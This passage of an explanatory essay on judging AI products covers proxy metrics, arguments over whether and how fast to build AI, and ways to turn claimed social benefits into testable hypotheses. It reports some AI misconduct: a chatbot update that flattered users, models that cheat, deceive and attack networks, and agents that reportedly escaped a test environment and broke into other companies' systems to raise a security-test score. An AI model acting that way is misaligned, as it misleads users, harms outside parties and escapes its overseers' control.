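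Automatic tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and are compared with the rest. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for flattery that could have confirmed this. It launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

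The A/B test was a weak check because it used some of the same information as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn good thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it judges A/B tests by those ratings, along with usage and side-by-side preferences. The expert testers were useful because nobody had trained the model to please them in particular.

OpenAI has an interest in how people see this episode, but its account is broadly credible because the company was admitting a mistake. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much more test users liked the new version or how many experts had doubts. It promised to test for flattery before future launches and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

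### AI summaries in Google Search

A company can also raise a proxy measure such as usage by giving people a feature they didn't ask for. In 2024, Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above American users' search results. In March 2025 it extended them to teenagers and to people who hadn't signed in, and by May they were available in more than 200 countries. Users could pick a view that showed only links, but they couldn't turn the summaries off. Google said that the summaries let people ask harder questions and find answers more easily. Its main evidence was a usage figure it reported in May 2025, that in its largest markets, such as the United States and India, people were using Google over 10% more for the kinds of queries that produce a summary.

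When people choose to use a feature, that is some evidence that they value it. But if the feature appears by default, the number who use it mostly reflects how many people already used the product. Google's figure is more informative than a count of users because it measures a change in what people did. However, people may search more because they like the answers, or because the first answer was unhelpful and they had to ask again.

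The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025 to study what people clicked on after a search. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. When there was a summary, they clicked on a source it cited in only 1% of visits. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative. Summaries appear more often for long searches phrased as questions, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference.

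Even if the summaries did reduce clicks, that could be good or bad for the user. Someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce and then closes the page has probably got what she wanted, but someone who asks about the dose of a medicine and does the same may have left with a wrong answer. To find out whether the summaries help, a researcher would have to give people questions with known answers, show the summaries to a randomly chosen half, and compare how many questions each group gets right. Websites that depend on visitors are worse off with fewer clicks, whether or not the summaries help users.

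### When a proxy is good enough

Designers have good reasons to use proxies such as user ratings. A company can collect a million ratings in a day, but finding out whether a chatbot's advice improved people's decisions might take a year and require asking questions that many of them would rather not answer. If every small change had to wait for such a study, the company would make very few changes, even to fix faults.

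Proxies are also often accurate. OpenAI pointed out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday user feedback, along with early usage and internal signals, had made its mistake clear. It began withdrawing the update on Monday.

In October 2020 the British app's developers changed its settings, and the number of alerts per infected user rose 2.9 times. The estimated effect on infections rose 2.4 to 2.8 times, though some of that rise would be built into any estimate that multiplies by the number of alerts. It is sensible for the developers to count alerts, since an app of this kind can prevent infections only by sending them. But maximising alerts would be a poor goal, because an app could do that by alerting everyone in the country every morning, and people would delete it.

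A proxy is most useful when someone has checked it against the real outcome and the product has not since been tuned to raise it. For example, a school district might use reading software that counts the words each child reads correctly. The district could give children in a few schools a comprehension test at the end of the year and see whether those whose word counts improved most also understood more. If they did, it could use the word count in its other schools and test less. It would need to repeat the check if the vendor began training the software to raise the count, because the easiest way to do that may be to give children easier stories.

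## Why "should this be built?" often goes unasked

A school district choosing between three AI reading tutors can spend months on price, privacy and accuracy without anyone asking whether it needs one. If a teacher does ask, she will probably hear that the software is coming anyway, that children will use something worse if the school doesn't provide it, that the district has already paid for the tablets, that the vendor can fix whatever worries her, or that she is against progress. Each reply is sometimes right, but any of them can end the discussion before anyone has considered whether the children would benefit. People use the same replies about far more powerful AI systems.

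### Three questions for designers

In 2011, Baumer and Silberman, in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, urged researchers who study how people use computers to value "the implication not to design". Studies in that field often end with advice for whoever builds the next system. Baumer and Silberman wanted researchers to be just as ready to report that a situation called for no system. They suggested that designers ask three questions:

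- Could an equally good low-tech or no-tech approach replace the technology? Someone had proposed putting temperature sensors in a garden to find the warmest spots for tomatoes. Gardeners have found those spots for hundreds of years, and a neighbour can also give advice about the soil.
- Might the technology do more harm than the situation it is supposed to improve? Churchgoers who saw a design for a handheld note-taking device thought that using it during services might disturb the "inner stillness" of worship.
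- Does the technology solve a version of the problem that suits a computer, instead of the problem itself? A carbon calculator can show that a hybrid car emits less than a petrol car, but it leaves out pollution from the battery and doesn't suggest buying a bicycle.

Designers can use the last question to check for solutionism, which Morozov criticized two years later. A district could ask all three questions about the reading tutor, starting with whether a volunteer who listens to children read would work as well.

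Baumer and Silberman did not test their alternatives, and asking a neighbour about tomatoes may work less well than using a sensor. Their three questions also cover only reasons against building, so a designer could answer them all without considering who would lose if nobody built the system. They also suggested that researchers publish the designs they had abandoned, with the reasons, and study what happens when people remove a technology they already use. Both suggestions would produce evidence for or against building.

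### "It will be built anyway"

The reply that someone else will build it anyway is correct if others would build the same thing at about the same time and use it on the same people, because refusing would then change nothing. Large language models nearly meet this condition, since several American and Chinese companies make them. Single projects usually don't meet it. If a school district turns down an AI reading tutor, no competitor will install one in its classrooms. The reply often sounds stronger than it is because the word "it" refers to AI in general at the start of the conversation and to one particular product by the end.

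Even when a technology is inevitable, that is a poor reason for a company to build it. Its benefits will arrive whatever the company does, so the company can take credit only for making the technology arrive sooner or work better. An executive who argues that AI is unstoppable can't consistently argue that patients will go without cures unless the company builds it.

Societies have sometimes held back technologies that scientists knew how to pursue. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but nobody is known to have cloned a person, and dozens of countries forbid human cloning. Such restraint can fail, as it did in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. Even then, a court sent him to prison and other scientists did not rush to copy him. AI would be much harder to hold back than cloning, because it has hundreds of millions of users and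 obvious military value.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because laws reward some uses of a technology and punish others. That is a good argument that governments can influence which AI systems companies build, but it doesn't show that any government could stop all of them. Believing that AI is inevitable can also help make it so. If senators accept that nobody can stop AI, as witnesses said at the hearings Leach studied, they have little reason to pass a law that might slow it.

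### "A rival will build it worse"

Anthropic has used a careful version of this reply to explain why it develops a technology it considers dangerous. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the company calls its work "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", companies focused on safety should be among the leaders.

For the bet to succeed, the rival's system must be worse in some way that matters, and the careful company must keep that system off the market, make it safer or protect people from it. Adding a good system to a bad one doesn't help. Suppose, as an invented example, that a careless company's AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careful company's AI has a 5% chance. If the careful company's product replaces the other, the risk halves. But if both are in use and the risks are independent, the chance of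 at least one disaster rises to 14.5% (1 − 0.90 × 0.95). The careful company then makes the world safer only if it cuts the rival's risk from 10% to below about 5.3%.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic influences how other companies approach safety. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He also expects carefully built AI to help defend people against careless or malicious AI, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His recruiting story is plausible, but he has an obvious stake in it, and a company can become interested in a safety practice without adopting it. Better evidence would be a record of which practices other companies adopted, when, and whether they had already planned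 to.

The rivalry argument can be right for each company and still produce a bad result for all of them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would prefer that everyone slow down. Each therefore has a reason to keep going, but also a reason to ask for a rule that would bind its competitors too. A company that uses the argument to defend its own speed but opposes every such rule is ignoring the second reason.

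A school district can fairly easily check its own version of the argument, which is that children who don't get a reading tutor at school may well use a general chatbot at home that does their homework for them. The district can ask parents how many children already do this. It should also find out whether those children would stop using the chatbot once they had the tutor, since otherwise they will use both.

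### "Too much has been spent to stop"

Suppose a district has spent $90,000 on tablets and training for its reading tutor, and running the tutor for another year will cost $30,000. The district should weigh only the $30,000 against the children's gains that year, because the $90,000 is spent whether or not it continues. It should continue if the gains will be worth $40,000, even though it will have spent $120,000 in all, and stop if they will be worth only $20,000.

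Past spending still matters indirectly, because it lowers the cost of continuing. A second district that owns no tablets would have to spend the whole $120,000, and could sensibly refuse a tutor that the first district should keep. The cost of continuing also includes any money the first district could recover by stopping. If it could sell its tablets for $15,000, another year would cost $45,000, and gains of $40,000 would no longer justify it. Stopping can also bring cancellation fees, or leave the district paying for a contract it can't break. A technology company with a 30-year lease on a data centre, for example, owes the rent whether or not it trains another model.

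People often give past spending too much weight. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer gave discounts to randomly chosen buyers of season tickets at a university theatre. Those who had paid full price went to more plays during the first half of the season, even though everyone held the same ticket. Organisations may be more careful with money than theatregoers, but a manager who approved a project also has a reputation to protect.

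Technology projects are especially prone to this mistake because the evidence against them tends to arrive late. Early in a project, it is easy to change course but hard to predict the effects, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. The district will have paid for a year of software before it has a year of test scores to judge it by. It could protect itself by deciding, before it buys the software, what results would make it stop using it.

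### "Ethics means improving the design"

Organisations that write principles for ethical AI usually discuss how to build it, and seldom whether to. *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019) analysed seven public statements issued between December 2015 and May 2018 by groups such as OpenAI, the industry-led Partnership on AI, and the police equipment company Axon. The statements described AI as certain to arrive, yet also as the responsibility of experts. They examined design decisions closely but barely considered business decisions. The paper concluded that the statements offered "better building" as the only way forward.

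Greene and colleagues found one partial exception. The Toronto Declaration, drafted largely by human rights groups, said companies "should consider not deploying" a system whose risks of violating rights were too high or impossible to reduce. This comes late, since a company can deploy only what it has already built. But Greene and colleagues also quote a promise by the Partnership on AI to oppose "the development and use" of AI that would violate human rights or international conventions. Taken literally, that rules out building some systems, so their conclusion is slightly too strong. Google's principles, published just after their sample ended, listed uses of AI that the company would not pursue, including weapons, but Google removed the list in 2025.

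Improving the design is the right response when designers can change the feature that causes the harm and the system is otherwise worth having. If a reading tutor misunderstands children with strong accents, the vendor should train it on more of their speech. Face recognition is a harder case. After researchers showed that it often failed on people with dark skin, Microsoft worked to make it more accurate for everyone. Greene and colleagues quote the technologist Nabil Hassein, who asked whose interests would be served by systems "capable of reliably identifying Black people". If the objection is to police surveillance, better accuracy could make the harm worse.

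*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) describes the question as a choice between repairing a system and abandoning it, and says that most research and policy has concentrated on repair. An organisation set up to make AI safer will naturally write about how to do that, much as a hospital's code of ethics doesn't cover whether hospitals should exist. This omission matters only if nobody else is responsible for deciding whether particular products should be built.

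An advisory board can ask whether a product should be built, but Axon's ethics board had no veto, so it could stop a product only when management was willing to listen. When management refused, the board could only make the refusal embarrassing. Axon's chief executive said it would be "naive and counterproductive" to deny police the new technologies. In 2019, however, the company accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. Three years later it announced plans for drones carrying Tasers in schools, although most of the board had opposed even a small trial with police. Axon paused the project after a public outcry, and nine board members resigned.

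### "Objectors are against progress"

If someone opposes every new technology, their opposition to a school district's reading tutor is weak evidence that the tutor is bad, so a listener has some reason to discount it. But their reasons may still be good, and the district can check those reasons without knowing the person's other opinions.

Many people who object to building a particular technology are not against technology in general. Baumer and Silberman anticipated the accusation that they were, including a recommendation headed "Don't Stop Building" and mentioning that they had built computer systems themselves. Even the Luddites, the English textile workers whose name has become an insult, included skilled men who worked with machines every day and objected mainly to employers using new ones to cut wages.

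*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked 295 members of the American public to choose a use for AI and say whether it should be developed. About 50 said no. Of these, 55% also thought a general AI system like today's chatbots should not exist, compared with 14% of all participants. A general dislike of AI may therefore explain about half of the objections, while the rest came from people who accepted the technology but rejected one use of it.

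Calling critics backward can still be effective. For example, a vendor who calls a teacher backward doesn't have to discuss the children. Johnson and colleagues list discrediting or ignoring criticism among the tactics that owners of harmful algorithms used to avoid scrutiny.

### What makes organisations stop

Organisations do sometimes decide against a system. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, distinguish non-development, a decision not to build a proposed system, from abandonment, a decision to stop building or using one. They looked for both in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms. They searched its 2,109 entries, as of October 2025, for words such as "suspension" and "scrapped" and found 143 candidates. They excluded 52 of these, for example because the organisation had only modified the system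 or later brought it back.

In 77 of the remaining 91 cases (85%), the organisation stopped only after the system was in use, and in about 5% it stopped at the proposal stage. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 cases, including discrimination in 41 and privacy or security in 41.

Projects that fail quietly inside a company rarely reach such a database, so Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI. Twenty-eight of them described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned, and five that had continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. Respondents could give several reasons for each project, and their reasons were very different from those in the database:

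| Reason for stopping | Database cases (of 91), in the paper's text | Database cases (of 91), in the paper's table | Practitioners' cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from people involved | 48 | 45 | 8 |
| Legal concerns | 38 | 37 | 1 |
| Technical problems during development | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Problems within the organisation | 3 | 10 | 9 |

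The paper's text and table give different counts for four of the six reasons. Most of the differences are small, and the table's 23 technical problems may be an error, since the text gives that number for poor model performance alone. The difference between three and ten organisational problems is more serious, though even ten would be a small share of 91.

The database and survey results differ partly because of how cases and respondents were selected. People add a case to the AIAAIC Repository because somebody has complained of harm, so ethical concerns were bound to be common there. The survey is small, and its respondents volunteered through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops. Neither source can show how often organisations consider a system and decide against it, because most such decisions leave no public record. The 4.3% figure (91 cases) is only the share of known controversies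 in the database that ended in abandonment.

The survey still provides useful examples. Only one of the 12 abandoned projects had reached deployment. Two teams struggled to get reliable correct answers to check their models against but trained them anyway. One respondent warned a client that an AI system for extracting details from leases might invent facts, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". None of the five projects that continued against a respondent's judgement involved an ethical concern. Most respondents said their organisation had no particular process for deciding whether to build. Many thought their organisation would probably return to the abandoned project, for instance when it had more staff or time.

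Chappidi and Singh recommend arguing from cost. A company that ignores a privacy objection may listen when someone adds up the likely legal bills. Organisations may also give cost as their own explanation. Critics accused Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, of spreading misinformation, but a university spokesperson's public statement mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. Arguing from cost works when a harmful system is also expensive, but it will miss harmful systems that are cheap, which will probably become more common as AI tools make software cheaper to build.

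When a harmful system is already in use, stopping it usually takes outside pressure. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, and in 24 of them the algorithm was abandoned. In those cases, someone typically noticed a harm, and the people affected or their supporters gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owner. Eventually the owner, a court or a regulator ended the system's use. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public records, so 24 out of 40 can't be read as a success rate.

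In Arkansas, an algorithm sharply cut the hours of home care that some disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. One recipient asked the state to switch it off and go back to assessments by a person. Nobody in the state could explain that recipient's cut, yet officials resisted, and ending the algorithm's use took three years and a court ruling. A review before the launch, when changing course would have been much easier, might have examined how the new system compared with the old assessments.

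### People who lose when nobody builds

A decision not to build can also hurt people, though they are hard to identify. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If a district rejects a reading tutor that would have worked, some pupils will read worse than they could have, and neither they nor their parents will know it.

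Mun and colleagues asked members of the public to imagine uses for AI now and in five to ten years, choose the one that AI would change most, and describe the good and bad effects of developing it and of not developing it. In the end, 83% said their chosen use should be developed. When asked what harm would come from not developing it, about a third described limits on human potential, such as time wasted on tedious work, and a quarter described losing information, help or services. About 17% said there would be no harm. Many also saw benefits in not developing it, including less dependence on technology (26%) and more secure jobs (18%).

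A participant's rating of the harm from not developing a use was the strongest predictor of whether they supported it, ahead of its expected benefits and possible harms. This suggests that people who judge a technology think about what they would lose without it. But the influence may also run the other way, since someone who already likes an idea will probably imagine a greater loss. The 83% figure is also a poor measure of support for AI, because participants were judging ideas they had picked themselves. The final question, as the paper summarises it, reminded them of the harms of not developing the use but not of the benefits.

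In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test, a way to check whether people are simply attached to how things are now. It applies to anything that can go up or down. If someone thinks that both raising and lowering it would be bad, they should explain why the present level is the best one. If they can't, they may have status quo bias.

Suppose pupils in a district spend ten minutes a day on reading software. A board member who opposes both twenty minutes and none should be able to explain why ten is better than either. Teachers may have planned their lessons around it, and Bostrom and Ord accept that the burden or risk of a change can justify keeping things as they are. But if the only reason is that the schools have always done it this way, the board has not really considered how much time pupils should spend on the software.

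The test is just as difficult for people who defend the present speed of AI development. Competition, investment and the supply of chips determine that speed, and nobody chose it because it was best for society. Somebody who opposes both slowing down and speeding up should explain why those forces produced the right speed. Andreessen, who wants to go faster, passes easily, and so does someone who wants to stop. The test can therefore expose a bias, but it can't show whether more or less technology would be better.

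It also leaves open who a decision not to build would harm. As with delay, that depends on whether the technology works, since no one loses anything when a district turns down useless software.

### Whether, when and how fast

Someone who objects to a project may want to cancel it, postpone it or slow it down, and these are separate decisions. A school district might decide it wants a reading tutor, wait for the results of a trial, and then introduce it in one school at a time. In 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to discuss the same choices in public.

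In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the tools were for use "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI also gave no date in its response, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

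A week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, apparently to get a better score on a security test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had made OpenAI pause its training. So a company can pause training on its own for a while, at least when the danger is immediate and comes from its own systems.

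Amodei called for slower progress in September. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. None of them had to slow down unless the others did. Their endorsements still undermine one form of the inevitability argument, because executives who say they would go more slowly under a common rule can't also say that nothing could slow them.

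Amodei's case for slowing down depends largely on timing. He thinks the pause some researchers proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argues, models could cheat, deceive and attack computer networks, so an extra year or two would let researchers learn how to prevent this. This is a sensible way to judge any delay, because waiting is worthwhile only if people use the time to find something out. It also means that companies should do the research during the delay, and he proposes that outside evaluators check that they do.

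Amodei is much firmer about whether to build. In his November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he adds, "we would stop". In principle, that makes the decision to build depend on evidence, but it is hard to hold Anthropic to this promise unless it says in advance what evidence would change its mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

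The forecaster Eli Lifland shares many of the same concerns but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States could not do it alone. But he accepts the rivalry argument if the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race. In that case, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. He and Amodei therefore disagree mostly about how long the safety research will take and whether China would keep an agreement, and evidence could help settle both questions.

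Karpf thinks the AI industry should not be left to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was ahead in the AI race when he proposed slowing it. Limiting the speed of development can protect whoever is ahead. That is a reason to examine the terms of any rule closely and have someone other than the companies write it, but it is not evidence that the present speed is safe.

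## Restating a claimed benefit as a testable hypothesis

Suppose a benefits agency announces that a new chatbot will "improve access to support". The agency can report some success whatever happens to its applicants. If no more of them receive benefits, for example, it can count chatbot conversations instead. Because no result could show that the claim is false, a good result is only weak evidence for it.

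A social claim becomes a social hypothesis when somebody adds enough detail that evidence could refute it. The term is only a label for what several separate proposals have in common. Some of the proposals concern research papers, while others concern products on sale or classroom trials, and none sets out the whole procedure below.

### Six steps from a claim to a test

1. State the claim, including any benefit that a brochure only implies.
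2. Name the people, the setting, the outcome, the comparator and the time span. The comparator is whatever the system has to beat, such as current practice or the same money spent on something else.
3. State the mechanism by which the system is supposed to produce the outcome.
4. Fix in advance what result would count as failure.
5. Choose evidence as strong as the claim.
6. Publish the result and act on it, whichever way it comes out.

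The second step usually takes the most work. "The AI tutor improves reading" might become "Seven-year-olds in this district who use the tutor for 15 minutes a day will score higher on a comprehension test in June than similar children who spend that time reading to a volunteer." A teacher who thinks the test is poor or the volunteers are badly trained can then object to that specific part of the claim.

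In *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025) want researchers to register the proposed mechanism before a trial begins. They argue that earlier good results are not enough, because people easily mistake correlation for causation. A known mechanism also helps a district judge whether a result will carry over to its own schools. If an AI tutor works by correcting mistakes that a busy teacher misses, it will probably help less in a class of eight. But they go too far in calling AI teaching software unreliable until someone can explain why it works. A good trial can establish a benefit without explaining it, and doctors used aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked.

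Deciding in advance what result would count as failure stops people from searching the results for anything that improved. If an agency measures 20 unrelated outcomes and the chatbot affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95²⁰). The Dutch health minister declined to set a target for uptake of the contact-tracing app, so he did not specify in advance what level of uptake would count as failure.

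Planning for the evaluation also has to start early, as the British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* advises. Once every office has the chatbot, the agency can no longer compare offices that have it with offices that don't.

Publishing a result is of little use if the agency can later change the claim without leaving a record. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares three yearly releases of the US government's public list of its AI systems, which grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025. The researchers had to match many entries by title and description, because the 2024 list had no identification numbers and agencies often renamed their systems. Of 272 uses that agencies had classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44 fell outside the new "high-impact" category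 in 2025. The agencies then no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for those uses, and most gave either no reason for the change or a stock sentence. Some of these changes may have been correct, but a reader can't tell which. A published hypothesis therefore needs a permanent number and a visible record of every change.

### Three excuses for not defending social claims

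Researchers rarely take even the first step. *Dead Zone of Accountability*, by Kou, Calacci and Lin, argues that machine-learning researchers should defend social claims like any other claim to knowledge. It uses "claim-reality gap" for the difference between what researchers say a method can do, technically or for society, and what happens when people use it. One of its examples is a 2014 paper that described face recognition as "closely approaching human-level performance". Kou and colleagues set that claim beside the case of Robert Williams, an American whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition error. The arrest shows how badly such software can fail, but not that the 2014 paper's wording contributed, and they leave tracing such links to later work.

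They call the gap a "dead zone of accountability", a part of the field that resists scrutiny, and respond to three excuses for not addressing it.

One excuse is that "it isn't our job" because machine-learning scientists train to build models, nobody can foresee every use of a model, and policing what they say about society would restrict free inquiry. Kou and colleagues answer that scientists can do something without doing everything, and that they aren't asking anyone to become a social scientist. Experienced readers may discount grand promises, but other people read them too. Outside pressure can also improve science. In the 1980s, AIDS activists objected to drug trials that used very uniform groups of patients, and researchers developed a second kind of trial that was closer to ordinary medical practice.

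Researchers might delete their social claims rather than test them. The counterargument is that reviewers, funders and the public would infer the claims anyway, because the field rewards work that seems useful. Deleting the words would only prevent the claims from being examined.

Kou and colleagues reject the objection that tracing a vague promise in a paper to a harm years later is too hard and should be left to practitioners. Nobody yet knows how to do this, but they argue that something unknown may still be knowable, and they call this kind of pessimism "intellectual laziness".

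The first reply is convincing. An author who writes that a method will help hospitals has already chosen to talk about hospitals, so asking for her evidence adds no new duty. The second reply overlooks a simple remedy. A researcher can't stop readers from imagining uses, but she can write that she tested her method only on recorded speech and knows nothing about its effects in classrooms. The third excuse doesn't apply, because testing a claimed benefit only requires finding out whether it occurred, not tracing a harm back to its source.

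Kou and colleagues also blame what they call "computational capture", in which research habits and incentives push practical goals aside in favour of scores on shared tasks. They propose two research agendas, both in collaboration with specialists in how people use computers:

- Researchers would collect social claims from published papers, and work out others from real applications with the help of experts in those fields and civic groups. They would sort the claims into categories and record, with examples, what evidence people commonly offer for each.
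- They would also list the main forms of evidence, from benchmark comparisons to feedback from the field, and develop tools for presenting it. One such tool is a diagram for each claim that shows which evidence supports it and how.

The diagrams could help a school board or an official quickly see when only a benchmark score supports a promise about children. The catalogue is riskier because, if most papers now support classroom claims with benchmark scores, a list of common practice will include them, and new researchers may conclude that they are enough. Somebody would also have to judge which evidence is adequate. Kou and colleagues hope researchers will accept these proposals because being able to defend practical claims would give them a new kind of authority. A conference could test that hypothesis too, by asking for the diagrams in one track and not in another.

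### Evidence as strong as the claim

In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) surveyed research on "agentic" AI for social good, meaning systems that plan, coordinate, use tools or otherwise pursue goals in fields such as health and disaster relief. They organised their search around the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, found 177 candidates and kept 112 papers published between 2015 and 2026. Two language models, given only titles and abstracts, labelled each paper on eight points, including location, form of evaluation and whether anyone had used the system. One of the researchers labelled 50 papers without seeing the models' answers, and where the labels differed, the researcher's replaced the models'.

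They found that 82 of the 112 papers named no place at all. Another 16 claimed a broad or global scope, and only 14 named a particular country, city, region or population. Just 28 reported any small test or real use, and in only five of those was the system working in the field. The main forms of evaluation were as follows, with the remaining papers being literature reviews or mixtures:

| Main form of evaluation | Papers (of 112) | What it can support |
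|---|---|---|
| Conceptual study | 36 | The idea is coherent |
| Simulation | 30 | The agents coordinate under simulated conditions |
| Benchmark | 12 | The system performs certain tasks |
| Study with users | 11 | People can use it, and respond in certain ways |
| Field study | 5 | Certain things happened in one real setting |

The last column applies Nemkova and colleagues' proposed rule that evaluation should match the social claim. They say that a simulation can support a claim about coordination and a benchmark can support one about task performance, but neither can support a claim of benefit to a community. The other three entries extend their rule. Authors who lack stronger evidence should limit what they claim.

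The survey identifies five gaps in the research: some social goals get little attention without explanation, most papers name no place, few include user or field tests, authors rarely justify how complex or autonomous their systems are, and they rarely document failures. The counts support the second and third gaps well. The last gap may be real, but claiming it breaks the survey's own rule, because none of the eight labels recorded whether a paper discussed failures, and an abstract seldom would.

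Its most striking result also needs a correction. None of the 47 papers on institutional and social goals named a concrete place, compared with six of the 38 on health and welfare. But the researchers placed each paper under the lowest-numbered goal it addressed. One of the 39 papers that addressed peace, justice and strong institutions did name a place, so it must have been counted under another heading. One in 39 is still remarkably few, since a system that advises on the law has to apply the law of a particular country.

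Nemkova and colleagues end by proposing a minimal reporting standard. Papers should state the intended setting and community, the social claim and the evidence for it, how affected people were involved, the reasons for the system's design and autonomy, and the system's limits and how it can fail. This would be a clear improvement, but the standard doesn't require a comparator or a point at which the claim would fail, so an author could meet it in full and still make a claim that no result could refute.

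Narrow technical claims can also go beyond their evidence. *Position* (Oh, 2026) examined ten public rankings of AI models. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the leader lacked at least one property that readers normally assume a winner has, such as a lead that is large enough to matter or one that remains when a single dataset is removed.

Developers don't need strong evidence of benefit from the start. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* separates four questions: whether the model behaves as intended, whether the product leads to meaningful interactions, whether it helps users think, feel or act differently, and whether access to it improves their lives. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* presents the same framework and warns funders not to demand studies of the last question too early. That is sensible for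 a prototype that changes every week, because a year-long trial would measure a version that no longer exists. But a vendor could use the same reasoning to put off a trial for years while claiming that its product teaches children to read. Until the vendor has studied children's reading, it should claim only what it has tested, for instance that the software recognises misread words.

### Checking first that the system works

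A simple check of whether a system works at all can sometimes make an expensive trial unnecessary. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that critics of AI, like its promoters, tend to assume that systems do what their sellers say. For example, people may debate whether a hiring tool is fair to women without asking whether it can identify good employees. If a product doesn't work, they write, it has no benefits to weigh against its costs.

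They examined 283 failures between 2012 and 2021, taken from the database of AI controversies that Chappidi and Singh later used, and sorted the causes into four groups:

- **Impossible tasks.** Researchers at one university announced software that would infer criminality from a face.
- **Engineering failures.** Idaho built a formula for setting disability assistance from historical records, two thirds of which it had to throw out because of errors.
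- **Failures after deployment.** Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face recognition searches.
- **Failures of communication.** A start-up sold accounting by AI while dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

Benefits agencies have particular reason to test the claims made for automated systems. Raji and colleagues report that Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases, and that one man it accused went bankrupt before the state cleared him. In Indiana, denials of welfare applications rose by 54% under an automated system.

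This approach also has a legal advantage. Proving that an algorithm discriminates can be difficult, but American consumer protection law already forbids misleading claims about what a product does, even if the seller did not intend to deceive. Public agencies can also write performance requirements into their contracts.

Raji and colleagues chose cases in which the technology had failed, so their collection can't show how often AI fails. Parts of their argument are also out of date. They called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature" four years before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, and current models can do much that 2022 models could not. But a model that can prove theorems may still apply last year's benefit rules. A benefits agency could test its chatbot on 300 past applications whose correct answers it knows. If the chatbot made no serious mistakes, the agency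 could be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes on similar applications was below about 1%.

### A worked example: a chatbot or more caseworkers

The following case is invented. A state agency has $2 million a year to help people who apply for housing benefit. It could buy a chatbot, or it could hire 25 more caseworkers at $80,000 each. The chatbot has passed the test on past applications, and the agency writes down this hypothesis:

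| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot gets money to eligible people sooner |
| People | Everyone eligible who contacts the agency to apply |
| Setting | The agency's local offices, under ordinary conditions |
| Outcome | Share of eligible applicants whom the agency pays within 30 days of first contact |
| Comparator | The same $2 million spent on caseworkers, which should achieve 60% |
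| Time span | Six months of applications, starting three months after launch |
| Mechanism | The chatbot asks for missing documents at once, so fewer applications stall |
| Target | The chatbot must reach 65% |
| Safety limit | Wrongful refusals at most two percentage points higher than with caseworkers |

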